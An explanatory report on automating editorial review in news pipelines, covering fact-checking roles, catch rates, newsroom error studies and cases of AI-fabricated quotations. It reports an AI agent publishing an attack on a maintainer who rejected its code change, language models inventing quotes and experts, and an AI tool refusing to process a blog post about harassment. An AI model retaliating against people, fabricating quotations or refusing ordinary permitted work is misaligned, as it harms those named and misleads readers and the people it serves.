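# Replacing Editorial Review in Fully Automated Content Pipelines

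## What is editorial review, and what does it mean to automate it?

Editorial review is the reading and checking a publisher does before publishing a writer's draft. Editors, fact-checkers and lawyers do most of it, to keep false, unlawful, stolen or confusing material from being published. Borel (2021), in *Science Editing*, traces the formal version in American magazines to *Time*, which launched a fact-checking system in 1923. Editorial review differs from the work of groups such as PolitiFact, which check claims politicians have already made.

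An automated pipeline is a chain of software steps that selects, drafts, checks and publishes text. It is fully automated when no person reads the text before publication. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, usually does the drafting and checking. The model often runs as an agent, which means it can carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web, without a person directing each one. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database with about 30 outlets worldwide that have built their newsrooms around such agents. Some of these outlets have an editor read every story, while others automate almost everything.

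Whether software can take over editorial review depends on what the reviewers did, which is easiest to see by following one story.

### One story through a newsroom

Suppose a freelance writer offers a well-staffed regional newspaper a story about Harrow Coaches, an invented company that drives children to school. The writer claims that 11 of the company's 46 buses stayed on the road for months after their brake inspections were due. The writer has a leaked maintenance log and a mechanic who will talk.

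The commissioning editor (often called the "assigning editor" in American newsrooms) has to decide whether the writer is real and whether the story is worth running. *Wired* and several other outlets published articles by a "Margaux Blanchard" and later removed them because they appeared to be AI inventions. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reports that one magazine editor who doubted a Blanchard pitch described a hypothetical interviewee to show what the magazine wanted, and Blanchard promised to interview that person. To judge whether a story is worth running, the South African editor Daneel Knoetze wants the pitch to read like the hypothesis in a criminal investigation, with a possible crime, a suspect and evidence within reach, according to *From the Pitch Stage to the Write Up* by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The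 Harrow pitch has all three, but the editor should still check for conflicts of interest, such as whether the writer's brother owns a rival coach firm.

The line editor works on structure and sense, and keeps asking where claims came from. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) tells its editors at this stage not to move a story forward if it contains anything they don't understand. In the Harrow draft, the word "overdue" is unclear. If the inspections were overdue only under the company's own timetable, which is stricter than the law, there may be no story.

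The writer then gives the fact-checker a copy with a source noted for every fact. The checker goes through it line by line, comparing the mechanic's quotes with the recording and the count of eleven with the log. A good checker also asks whether the log is a sound source, and phones the mechanic. In a guide for GIJN, Mariam Elba, who once led the fact-checking desk at the news site *The Intercept*, offers a useful test, which is whether the checker can imagine realistic counter-evidence that would force a correction. This work is slow, and *Discover* magazine's target for a 3,100-word feature was 25 hours, according to *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018).

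The standards editor checks whether the newspaper obtained the story fairly, including whether Harrow had a proper chance to respond and, if the mechanic is anonymous, whether the story tells readers why. If the writer had wanted to pose as a job applicant to enter the depot, Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* would have required a discussion with the standards editor and a lawyer's approval first.

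The lawyer then does the pre-publication legal review, checking for defamation, invasion of privacy, contempt of court (here, publishing something that could interfere with a trial) and similar risks. For each damaging sentence, the lawyer asks who could sue over it and what the newspaper could show a judge.

Last, the copy editor checks names, dates, grammar and arithmetic. The draft calls 11 of the 46 buses "almost a third" of the fleet, but they make up 24 percent. Copy editors also write headlines, which the University of Kansas' *What is Copy Editing?* treats as extremely important because some people read nothing else. A headline about "death-trap buses" would make a stronger claim than anything in the log and could undo the lawyer's work.

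Few newsrooms have six people for this, so one person often does several of the jobs, and the order varies. At OCCRP, where stories accuse powerful people of wrongdoing, an investigation gets on average two edits before the fact-check and one after. The editor-in-chief then checks for both standards and legal problems in a single read.

### Four faults

These people are looking for many things, but four faults matter most when software takes their place.

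Fabrication is presenting something invented as real, such as a made-up quote from a mechanic the writer never reached. Intent to deceive matters morally, but the reader is misled either way, so the word also covers a model's inventions.

Defamation is, roughly, publishing a false and damaging claim about someone. The legal test is more exact and varies between countries. The Harrow story, for example, might say the company's director forged inspection certificates when the forger worked at a garage with a similar name.

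Plagiarism is "presenting someone else's language or work as your own", according to a summit on the subject reported by Poynter (2013), a journalism institute. Here the writer copies two paragraphs on brake regulations from a rival weekly without credit.

A privacy breach is publishing something that a person could reasonably expect to keep private, without a public interest strong enough to justify it. The story mentions that one of the drivers is being treated for depression, which has nothing to do with the brakes. How the reporter got the information can also matter. Borel mentions trespassing and illegal surveillance.

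The driver's diagnosis and the stolen paragraphs may both be accurate, so both could pass even a good fact-check. A publisher that automates only fact-checking has therefore automated only part of what its editors did.

### What each check needs

Sorting editorial checks by the material they require is a better guide to what software can take over than sorting them by job title, because a single fact-checker does several quite different tasks.

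| What the check needs | Questions about the Harrow story |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Is 11 out of 46 "almost a third"? Does the headline go further than the story? Which sentences accuse a named person? |
| The source documents | Does the log list eleven overdue buses? Are the mechanic's words on the recording? |
| The outside world | Does the mechanic exist? Is the log genuine? What is Harrow's answer? Has another newspaper already printed these paragraphs? |

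A source check compares a draft with the documents it came from, while an outside check tests the draft's claims against evidence from outside those documents. A source check is only as reliable as the documents, so a draft that accurately reports a forged maintenance log will pass.

Software can easily get the text, and a publisher can supply the documents. An agent can also do some outside checks, such as searching the web for an earlier version of a paragraph or looking up a company register. Getting a person to answer is harder. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, describes an agent called Winnie that applied for a freelance job and claimed it could interview people. It sent 113 emails to 63 organisations and got one reply, from Pachal, and no interviews. This is only one agent, and it was asking strangers for a favour, whereas a company facing an accusation has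 much more reason to reply, whether a person or an agent is asking. Still, the obstacle here was getting people to respond, and a better model would not obviously remove it.

### The steps of a pipeline

Most automated pipelines have the same five steps: collect, select, draft, review and publish. One example is Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site that Kahn describes. Each morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently of each other, and automated checks filter the results. The system then selects stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers fact-check the articles and stop publication if they find something wrong. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't select, review or approve any story before it appears.

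Collection and selection do some of a commissioning editor's work, and they can remove risk before there is anything to review. For example, Redazione Zero's charter bans crime and court reporting, and a site that never writes about criminal trials has far less need to check for contempt of court.

The first of three ways to do the review step is self-review, in which a model checks a draft that it wrote. For example, the pipeline might return the draft to the model with the sources and ask it to list every claim the sources don't support. The second is second-model review, in which the checker is a different model or a separate agent with its own instructions. Redazione Zero's verifiers are an example. This definition is broad enough to include two agents that run on the same underlying model. Such agents may make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to get the same items wrong, so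 the second catches fewer of the first's errors than its own accuracy would suggest.

The third way is human sign-off, in which a named person reads the text and decides whether to publish it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief and only human hire of *Journal Métro* in Montreal, verifies each AI draft before it appears. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a similar job at Cleveland.com, where a chatbot turns reporters' material into articles and a "rewrite specialist" fact-checks them. In *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, Tobitt covers a trial at the Belgian publisher in which a person comes after a series of checking agents.

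A publisher can also publish some items automatically and have a person review others. Abu-Fadel gives the example of *Tucson Daily Brief* in Arizona, which publishes routine items from news feeds automatically, while its founder edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting.

Editors can sign off on a draft without reviewing it thoroughly. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that it is easy not to open the citations that come with an AI draft. An editor who skips them has checked only the text, even if the official workflow requires more. The Indian news site Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted copy its staff have to review, because the close reading was wearing them out.

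Review also has to happen before publication to stop mistakes from reaching readers. Daily News, an American company that lets people start AI-written local papers, has 45 titles, eleven of them without a local editor. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, the company uses AI to score each article on newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but only after publication. Such scores may still improve later articles.

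### Measuring a check

Two numbers describe how well any check works, whether a person or a program does it. The catch rate is the share of faults that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags.

Suppose a pipeline drafts 200 stories, of which 20 contain a serious fault and 180 are sound. A checker flags 15 of the faulty stories and 18 of the sound ones. Its catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent, and its false alarm rate is 18 out of 180, or 10 percent. If the pipeline holds back everything flagged, it publishes 167 stories, five of them faulty. The share of published stories that are faulty falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but 18 sound stories are also held back.

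If the drafting improves so that only four stories in 200 are faulty, the same checker catches three of them and raises about 20 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten flags are now wrong, although the checker is no worse than before. An editor who has to read those flags may soon stop taking them seriously. A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a check is worth having.

What happens after a check flags a story matters just as much. A blocking check stops the story from being published, while an advisory check only leaves a note. The style-guide assistant at dmg media, publisher of the *Daily Mail*, is advisory. It suggests edits that a person has to approve, according to *How dmg media is building an AI ‘foundational layer’ for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026). At Moj Kraj, a Croatian local news site described by Abu-Fadel, drafts need a minimum score to qualify for publication,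 and only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 a day reach it.

Human checks also differ in whether they can stop a story. In Mediabistro, a site for media workers, Robert McGuire recalls a junior fact-checker at a weekly newspaper group who could stop stories that the desk editors had already approved. *Rolling Stone*'s fact-checkers had no such power in 2014. Borel recounts that they questioned thin sourcing in "A Rape on Campus", an account of an alleged assault at the University of Virginia, and their superiors overruled them. The story was discredited after publication and cost the magazine millions.

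In a fully automated pipeline, no human reads an advisory note before the story is published. The note affects what is published only if another program acts on it, by holding the story or sending it back for a rewrite. Without that step, the checker in the example could flag 15 faulty stories and all 20 would still be published.

### The fair comparison

The newspaper took more care over Harrow Coaches than is typical. Borel and colleagues surveyed outlets that cover science and got usable answers from 79 of them. Only 34 percent gave fact-checking to dedicated fact-checkers and 15 percent to copy editors, while roughly half left it to the writers, the editors or both. Some editors described using a "sniff test", in which they checked a claim if it sounded wrong. Lawyers "sometimes" vetted stories. The sample leans towards specialist science publications, and outlets that care about checking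 were probably more likely to answer, so newsrooms in general may well do less. Columbia Journalism Review (2018) reported that when the head of a science journalism programme asked 25 science editors whether they regularly worked with fact-checkers, about six raised a hand.

The figures on aggregation, the rewriting of other outlets' news, are the most relevant to automated publishing because many pipelines do the same. Borel and colleagues found that 39 percent of the outlets published aggregated material. About half of those outlets did not fact-check it at all, and another 19 percent checked only basics such as names and dates.

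Automated review should be compared with what a given publisher did before. An investigative outlet that replaces its fact-checkers and lawyer with a second model loses a great deal. A site that used to publish rewritten press releases without review might gain from even a mediocre check that can stop publication. For new outlets, which have no earlier process, the closest comparison is a small local paper with one busy editor or, in some towns, no coverage at all.

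Automation can remove a check even at publishers that never employed a checker. Under what Borel calls the newspaper model, the journalist is responsible for confirming the facts, and editors and copy editors only spot-check. (The magazine model gives the job to someone who had no part in the story.) Self-review resembles the newspaper model, except that the newspaper's reporter had usually spoken to somebody. A reporter on the Harrow story would have phoned the mechanic to write it, and might have noticed that he was vague about dates. A model that drafts from a press release or a meeting transcript never makes that call, so the publisher loses an outside check that no one had listed as part of editorial review.

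## How much do human reviewers catch?

No one has a reliable figure for the share of errors that a newsroom's editors catch. Since the 1930s, researchers have measured how many errors remain in newspapers after editing. To calculate a catch rate, they would also need to know how many errors the drafts contained, which is much harder to find out.

### Errors that reached print

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. They found mistakes in 46 percent of the articles they returned. Many others have copied this method, and it is now the usual one. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of eight such studies, from Charnley's to one published in 2005, in which the share of stories with errors fluctuates between 41 and 61 percent.

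For the largest study (2005), Scott Maier and Philip Meyer sent 4,800 stories from American newspapers to a main source in each one. The 3,287 sources who replied reported at least one hard factual error, such as a wrong name or date, in 48 percent of the stories, according to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012). Including "subjective" errors, meaning statements that are technically correct but misleading, raises the share to about 60 percent. The 2012 paper repeated the survey in Europe, where Swiss sources reported factual errors in 60 percent of stories and Italian sources in 52 percent. The Italian figure is only a rough indication because just 15 percent of the Italian sources replied.

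American newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors read each story before publication, so many of these errors had probably got past two people. The table lists the ten most common complaints from the American survey, with the material a reviewer would have needed to catch each one.

| Source's complaint | Share of stories | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | Knowledge of the events |
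| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | The full recording or notes |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | The recording or notes |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | The text and its sources |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | Often the text alone |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | The source documents |
| Numbers misleading | 12.7% | The source documents |
| Story understated | 10.6% | The text and its sources |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | The text, or a quick look-up |
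| Job title wrong | 8.5% | A quick look-up |

An editor who has only the draft can't tell an accurate quotation from an inaccurate one. Reviewers therefore couldn't have caught much of what the sources complained about unless they asked for the reporter's notes or phoned someone. Copy editors usually write the headlines, so the review stage probably introduced some of the headline errors.

Most of the errors were small. American sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The surveys had no separate category for fabrication, defamation, plagiarism or privacy breaches, so they give no rate for the faults that would worry a publisher most.

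An obvious weakness of this method is that it relies on sources to decide what counts as an error. In 1982, Tillinghast put the sources' complaints to reporters and found that the reporters often insisted they had been right. He concluded that much of the supposed error was a difference of opinion. Sources also go easier on reporters they know, which biases the results in the other direction. In Ireland in 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 free of error. The sample is small, but the result is close to what sources report.

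The American data are also old. Maier and Meyer collected them in 2002 and 2003, and Maier later told American Journalism Review that journalists no longer had as much time for scrutiny. Some stories had stopped getting a second reader. In a survey of 155 American newspapers that Maier describes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, only half always copy-edited stories they posted online.

### From error rates to catch rates

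These surveys count only the errors that survived review. Stories in the 2005 study averaged 1.36 errors each. If editors had caught half the errors, the drafts would have averaged about 2.7 each, and if they had caught nine in ten, 13.6. The published stories would have been the same in either case, so the surveys don't show what share of errors the editors caught.

Measuring how many errors human reviewers catch would require comparing drafts with published versions and counting the errors that editors removed, missed and added. Newsrooms have the material for this, but the Knight Science Journalism survey of fact-checking, the most detailed account of who does the work, contains no such count. Supporters of formal fact-checking told Borel and colleagues that checkers often catch mistakes by writers with years of experience, but gave no rate. One editor who wanted to hire a checker said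 the company first wanted clearer evidence that the position would make money, and that small gains in quality were hard to quantify. Most of the outlets that used fact-checkers gave them neither written guidelines nor training, so performance probably varies considerably between checkers.

Published corrections are a much worse measure of errors than the surveys. In a follow-up study described by Slate, Maier looked at 3,600 stories from ten newspapers. About 69 percent of the sources replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, just under 2 percent, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2 percent.

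One reason is that newspapers rarely hear about their mistakes. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that only about one source in ten told the paper about the errors they had found. Many thought the errors were too small to report, while others expected a complaint to achieve nothing or feared retaliation. In the follow-up study, sources said they had told the newspaper about errors in 130 stories, but only four corrections resulted.

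A publisher with few corrections may have made few errors, received few complaints, or ignored the complaints it received. The Associated Press (AP) issued 149 corrections in a month in early 2018, according to Poynter (2018). At 2,000 stories a day, that is about one correction for every 400 stories. The error rate in Maier's newspaper surveys was about 200 times as high, and the differences between agency stories and local features cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. When National Public Radio started looking for its mistakes more vigorously, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Even professional fact-checkers can have suspiciously few corrections. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) found that 19 of 62 European fact-checking organisations had published none between January 2024 and mid-October 2025.

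This also limits what we can learn from newspapers that changed their editing. Two researchers compared corrections at five American papers in the year before and the year after the papers outsourced copy editing. Corrections fell at one paper, rose at another and stayed about the same at three, according to Poynter (2016). These results don't establish that the outside editors were as good as the staff they replaced, because if papers correct only about 2 percent of their flawed stories, editing could get considerably worse without a noticeable change in the number of corrections. The American Press Institute adds that articles weren't randomly assigned to the two groups of editors, so something else may have changed at the same time.

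The same goes for an automated news site that points to its short list of corrections. A better test would be Charnley's method of sending stories to the people named in them and asking what is wrong. The publisher could then compare the result with the 48 percent for American newspapers, allowing for differences in the kind of story. This would compare the two processes as a whole, including reporting and writing, so it would not show how much the review step contributed.

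### Planted errors

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers flag. Including some clean drafts also gives a false alarm rate. Such trials are easy to run on a language model, which can read a thousand test items, but published trials with working editors or fact-checkers are hard to find. An experiment on copy editing described by the American Press Institute gave 119 students edited and unedited versions of news articles, but it measured how professional and well organised the articles seemed to readers.

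Hoaxes are the nearest thing to a trial on working journalists. In 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added invented quotations to the Wikipedia page of the composer Maurice Jarre, who had just died. *The Guardian* opened its obituary with one of them, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In 2015 John Bohannon published a deliberately bogus study claiming that chocolate helps people lose weight, and the German newspaper *Bild* reported it under the headline "Slim by Chocolate!", according to The Hill. An editor could have caught either hoax with a modest check, such as looking for the quotation outside Wikipedia or asking a nutrition scientist about the study.

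Hoaxes can't be used to measure reviewers' catch rate, though, because only the ones reviewers miss become known. An obituary editor who found no second source for the Jarre quotation and cut it would have left no record.

In 1999 Barbara Baerns studied how German daily newspapers handled news agency reports that contained errors. According to a summary by Porlezza and colleagues, about 90 percent of the agency material was correct, but the newspapers repeated the errors in the rest without correcting them. Another German study found that most factual errors in agency stories were already in the press releases behind them. Human reviewers may therefore catch almost none of the errors in this kind of copy. Editors had a reason to trust the agencies, and rechecking every item would have defeated the purpose of subscribing. But many automated pipelines start from the same material, and a model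 that only compares its draft with the press release would be no better at catching errors in the release.

### How Relotius got past the checkers

*Der Spiegel*, the German news magazine, had an extensive documentation department that checked the facts in every text. In December 2018 the magazine disclosed that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had been inventing people and events for years. He had written or worked on about 60 texts for the magazine and its website. Brigitte Fehrle, who sat on the commission of inquiry, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of them were incorrect or completely falsified.

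*Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of Der Spiegel's commission, describes how Relotius managed the people who checked his work. He asked them to recheck trivial points he claimed to be unsure of, then told them they didn't need to look up something else because he had it from the local police. When a claim could not be verified, he said he had seen it himself or had read the files on site. He also set up email addresses and Facebook accounts in the names of invented sources, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He tried to interfere with the online publication or English translation of at least six stories, presumably because the people he had written about might read them.

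The department was in effect checking the writer's work against sources, and he supplied much of the evidence. It could correct a date or the spelling of a town, but it had little chance of catching him.

People who looked beyond Relotius's own material found the problems quite easily. In November 2015, a reader checked one of his stories with simple Google searches and emailed a calm, detailed list of errors to the editor-in-chief's office. The secretaries forwarded it the same day to the editor-in-chief and Relotius's head of department, but the commission found no sign that anyone replied. In April 2017, a resident of Fergus Falls, Minnesota, which Relotius had written about at length, tweeted at the magazine that he had written fiction, but nobody there noticed. Another reader raised her doubts with Relotius, who talked her out of them.

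Juan Moreno, a freelancer, finally exposed Relotius. The magazine had paired the two, against Moreno's wishes, for a story about a vigilante group on the Mexican border. His editors at first dismissed his concerns, so he travelled to Arizona and met the supposed sources, who had never spoken to Relotius. Nearly two weeks after Moreno gave the editors his first evidence, the department published a cover story that Relotius had falsified in three places.

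Admiration had a lot to do with it. The heads of the department trusted Relotius absolutely, and a colleague called him the talent of the century. Fehrle adds that the reporters' department tended to mistake checking one another's work for distrust. Software has an advantage here because it could search the web for the checkable claims in every story, whether or not anyone suspected the writer. For the 2015 story, a few searches were enough. The trip to Arizona is harder to automate, and so is getting an editor to act on a warning. The magazine received three clear warnings about Relotius, and the commission believes that any of them could, in theory, have stopped him.

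### The calls Rolling Stone did not make

*Rolling Stone*'s retracted story "A Rape on Campus" (November 2014) rested on the account of a student it called Jackie, and the writer seems to have believed what she wrote. Columbia University's journalism school investigated at the magazine's request and found no evidence that she had invented facts (Associated Press, 2015). The investigators had her reporting records and drafts. Steve Coll, who led the inquiry, said the failure had involved "basically every level" of the newsroom (MPR News, *Report on retracted 'Rolling Stone' rape story cites 'systematic failing'*, 2015).

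When Columbia Journalism Review asked Coll whether one failure stood out, he named the handling of three friends who were with Jackie on the night of the alleged attack and had heard her story early on. The writer did not try to identify them independently. Jackie had not specifically asked the magazine to leave all such leads alone, so it could have followed at least some of them. A checker might have found that the draft perfectly matched the notes of Jackie's interviews, but that would not have replaced the missing outside check.

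Yet the magazine's checkers did question the sourcing before their superiors overruled them. The investigators agreed not to name the story's fact-checker because she was a junior employee without the final say, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. A trial with planted errors would count a doubt like the checkers' as a catch, even though the magazine still published the story.

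The share of faults a newsroom stops is the catch rate multiplied by the share of flags that someone acts on. If checkers flag 80 percent of serious faults and editors act on half of those flags, the newsroom stops only 40 percent. In an automated pipeline, the publisher can act on 100 percent of flags by blocking every flagged story, but then every false alarm blocks a story too.

### People checking a machine's draft

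Many publishers that use AI to write have a person review the text at the end, and that person may catch errors at a different rate than an editor reviewing human copy. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine even though other available information contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

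Automation bias could easily lead editors to make two kinds of mistakes. They might approve a fluent paragraph when the transcript that contradicts it is one click away, like the editors who don't open the citations in an AI draft. They might also stop checking figures because the software usually flags the bad ones. Much of the early research on automation bias studied pilots and other people supervising automatic equipment. Its findings are a reason to expect the problem among editors, but an error rate measured in a cockpit can't simply be applied to a newsroom, where the work and the time pressure are different.

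There are some recent estimates from Norway of how long the checking takes. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three news organisations what it costs them to keep a person in the process. At *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily, reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. (At its larger sister paper *VG*, a second model screens AI suggestions before a journalist sees them.)

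Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, says the reporter's check takes anywhere from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. The editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. Vold guesses that about one version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the model has missed what the reporter considers the main point. He says the model almost never makes things up.

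All of these figures are estimates, and nobody at the paper timed the work. Trattner also has a disclosed stake in the subject, because *Bergens Tidende* and its owner, Schibsted Media, are partners in his research centre and help to fund it.

By Vold's figures, the two checks together take one to four minutes, so in the slowest cases they use up most or all of the time saved on writing. This comparison slightly understates the time the AI saves, since an editor would presumably review a hand-written summary too. Checking clearly takes the reporter less time than writing.

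Reporters fix one in ten summaries, but the share that contain a fault may be higher. If reporters catch 80 percent of the faulty summaries, one summary in eight is faulty and one in 40 is published with a fault, which is one every two days at 20 summaries a day. The newspaper says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. This is mildly reassuring, but Maier's surveys suggest that most people who spot an error in a newspaper never report it.

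The speed of the check depends on who does it. The reporter has just finished the story and knows what the summary should say. Trattner contrasts this with office workers, who often have to check AI output on work they did not do. In one survey he cites, American employees said that each piece of polished but useless AI work took them nearly two hours to deal with. Those documents were longer, so the checker's knowledge does not explain the whole gap. Trattner also quotes Johanna Johansson of Schibsted, who finds invented material "surprisingly common" in AI output generally. He suggests that summarising a finished story may produce fewer errors, or that a checker who knows the story may spot them faster, but he can't separate the two effects.

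The few seconds that review takes at *Bergens Tidende* may not be enough when AI writes the whole story. If no one on staff reported the story, the reviewer has to find out what it should say before approving it.

### Nine minutes a story

A human reviewer may have little time for each article, as the business news site Quartz suggests. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026. He estimates that the reporter publishes about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewrites of material from other sources. The heavy use of AI is his inference, but it seems unlikely that one person could write that much without it.

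In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reporter would have just over nine minutes for each of the 52 stories. A twelve-hour day would allow almost 14. In that time the reporter has to find the story, produce the draft, check it and publish it. The articles average about 385 words, which takes perhaps a minute and a half to read, so the reporter could read every story and compare a few of its claims with the original article. There would not be time to phone people for each story.

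*Discover* magazine's target was 25 hours to fact-check a 3,100-word feature, or 124 words an hour. At that pace, checking one day of this reporter's output would take about 160 hours, a full day's work for 20 people. But *Discover*'s standard was unusually high, and many outlets that ran rewritten news never fact-checked it, so a quick read by one reporter may be no worse than what these stories would have received before AI.

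Quartz used to ask for more when its journalists wrote about a scientific study. In 2018 its checklist for these stories included looking at other research on the topic and understanding the statistics, according to Borel and colleagues. The reporter's recent subjects include AI drug research, energy, cybersecurity, the stock market and the best dog breeds for children. Nine minutes is not long enough to look up other research on a drug, let alone judge the statistics. Waugh also found no way to contact the reporter by email, so readers who spot a mistake can't easily tell the reporter.

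## How did AI errors get past newsrooms, and who found them?

Since 2023, publishers with working editors have printed made-up quotations and recommended books that don't exist. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases on the trade site Press Gazette, includes most of the eleven cases in the table.

| Case | Fault | Check that should have caught it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
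| CNET, a technology site (January 2023) | 41 of 77 AI-drafted finance explainers needed correcting | Comparing figures and names with sources | Outside critics, then CNET's own audit |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* and *Philadelphia Inquirer* (May 2025) | Summer reading list with non-existent books | Looking up the titles | Unclear |
| "Margaux Blanchard" in *Wired* and elsewhere (2025) | Invented author and untraceable interviewees | Looking up the author and the people quoted | *Wired*, over a payment request; Press Gazette, for other outlets |
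| "Victoria Goldiee" in several outlets (2025) | Quotes that the people named deny giving | Phoning the people quoted | An editor at The Local, in Toronto |
| Ars Technica, a technology site (February 2026) | Invented quotes from a real person | Comparing the quotes with his blog post | The man misquoted |
| Peter Vandermeersch's blog (March 2026) | Unverifiable quotes in 15 of 53 posts | Comparing the quotes with the reports he summarised | A freelance journalist |
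| *New York Times* (April 2026) | AI summary printed as a politician's words | Watching the speech | Apparently a reader |
| *Berlingske*, a Danish newspaper (May 2026) | Invented quotes and experts | Looking up and phoning the experts | A journalist at a rival newspaper |
| *The Future of Truth*, a book (May 2026) | 26 quotes that failed a later check | Comparing the quotes with their sources | A *New York Times* reporter |
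| "Caroline Williams" in *Science* (September 2026) | Impersonated author, two recycled quotes | Calling the real Williams; searching for the quotes | The real Williams |
| "Bogus Bylines" (July 2025 to October 2026) | Almost 100 articles under seven false names | Confirming who the authors were | OpenAI |

### Quotations nobody compared with the original

Four of the five quotation cases began when a writer asked a language model to find or condense what someone had said, and the model returned new wording that looked like a quotation.

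Ars Technica was covering Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of plotting software. He had rejected a code change from an AI agent, and an attack on him then appeared on the agent's website. Benj Edwards, a reporter, wanted verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog post about it. By his own account, he first tried an experimental AI tool, which refused to process the post because it described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and used it in the article as Shambaugh's own words. He was ill and rushing to finish, and did not go back to the blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A second journalist shared the byline.

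In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a model had made up the quotes because his site blocks AI agents from reading it. But if Edwards remembers correctly, ChatGPT had the full text and still got the quotes wrong. Giving a model the source document does not guarantee accurate quotations. A person or another program still has to compare the finished quotation with the original.

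At the *New York Times*, the Canada bureau chief used AI to find recent remarks by Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. In *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), a spokesperson says the tool supplied links to a video of a speech and purported quotes from it. The quotes were actually the tool's summary of his views. In the published article, Poilievre called politicians who switched parties "turncoats", but he did not call them that in the speech, according to the editors' note that Willison (2026) reproduces. Watching the video would have exposed the error. The newspaper's policy requires editors to review work that involves generative AI, but an editor who read only the article would have seen a plausible line from an opposition leader.

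The *Berlingske* article was about whether Denmark should protect its drinking water by purifying it or by banning pesticides. According to Tobitt, the journalist used a tool meant to summarise expert quotes from an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool produced experts even though that article was never included. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the rival newspaper *Information* could not find two of the three professors quoted. The third exists but works at a different university and had not spoken to *Berlingske*.

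The same article also misquoted the economists' report it covered. The economists had written that purification would have to become much cheaper to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty" in both estimates. The published quote left out the uncertainty. A reader could easily doubt a professor who has no web page, but would have no reason to suspect that words were missing from a quote. Only a comparison with the report would have revealed the omission.

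Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, was writing on his own blog, presumably without an editor. He used three chatbots to summarise reports and trusted the summaries. Menno van den Bos, a freelancer who investigated the posts for the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, found quotes he could not verify in about 28 percent of them. Vandermeersch attributed quotes to eight people, supposedly from a single magazine issue on the future of journalism. One of the eight wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) about searching for the words and not finding them in that issue or anywhere else. Vandermeersch told readers that he had noticed AI-generated quotes in two articles late in 2025 and had not corrected them.

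*The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI affects our sense of reality, went through far more editing than a news story does. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. His editors and proofreaders challenged citations. He says dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, but some of the errors that "read cleanly" survived.

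Rosenbaum also says that AI altered some of the quotes during editing. He has an obvious interest in blaming the tool, but if a model edits the text between rounds of review, a quotation can pass one check and be changed afterward. Quotations therefore need to be checked in the final text, after all human and automated edits.

### Writers nobody had met

*Wired* commissioned Blanchard to write about couples who marry in online games. According to the magazine's statement in Roush (2025), *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*, the editing "raised no alarms" and the writer responded to notes promptly and amiably. *Wired* admitted that the story did not get a proper fact-check or a second edit from a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

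After publication, the writer could not supply the information that *Wired*'s payment system required and asked for PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Both rated the story as likely human-written. The magazine concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at the details and corresponding further with the writer.

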